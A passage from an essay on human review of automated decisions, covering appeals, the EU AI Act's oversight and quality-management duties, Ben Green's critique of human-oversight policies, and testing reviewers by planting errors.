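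These duties rest on a company that can change the system. A reviewer who checks 60 drafts an hour can take the blame for a bad reply but can do little to prevent the next one. Since the signature shows only that someone clicked a button, I don't think approval under those conditions gives the customer much accountability.

The right to a hearing is a better argument for keeping people involved, but it doesn't require human reviewers to read every reply. The company could let any customer ask for a person with the power to change the decision. If 1% of customers did so and each case took 15 minutes, reviewers would spend 25 hours a day on cases where somebody had already reported a problem. But people can't appeal against an error they don't know about. For decisions that take something away from a person, the company could let software approve requests alone but require a human to make every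 refusal. This suits refunds better than prescriptions, where a wrong approval can do more harm than a wrong refusal.

European law combines the two approaches. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. This usually excludes ordinary customer-service assistants. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't require a person to approve every output. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

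The Act also requires process control, though it doesn't use the term. Developers need a quality management system with written procedures for testing before, during and after development, and they must collect and analyse data on how the AI system performs throughout its life. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for those uses until December 2027 at the latest, so a company should confirm the current date for its own system. Separately, EU data protection law lets people ask for a human to intervene in certain fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and contest the result.

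Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known case against relying on individual reviewers. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make matters worse by making a flawed algorithm look safe and shifting blame to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the plan before the system went live.

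A company could produce part of that evidence by planting errors and publishing how many its reviewers catch. Utah's monthly reports also provide some institutional oversight, but the state's medical board saw the plan only after patients had begun using the system.
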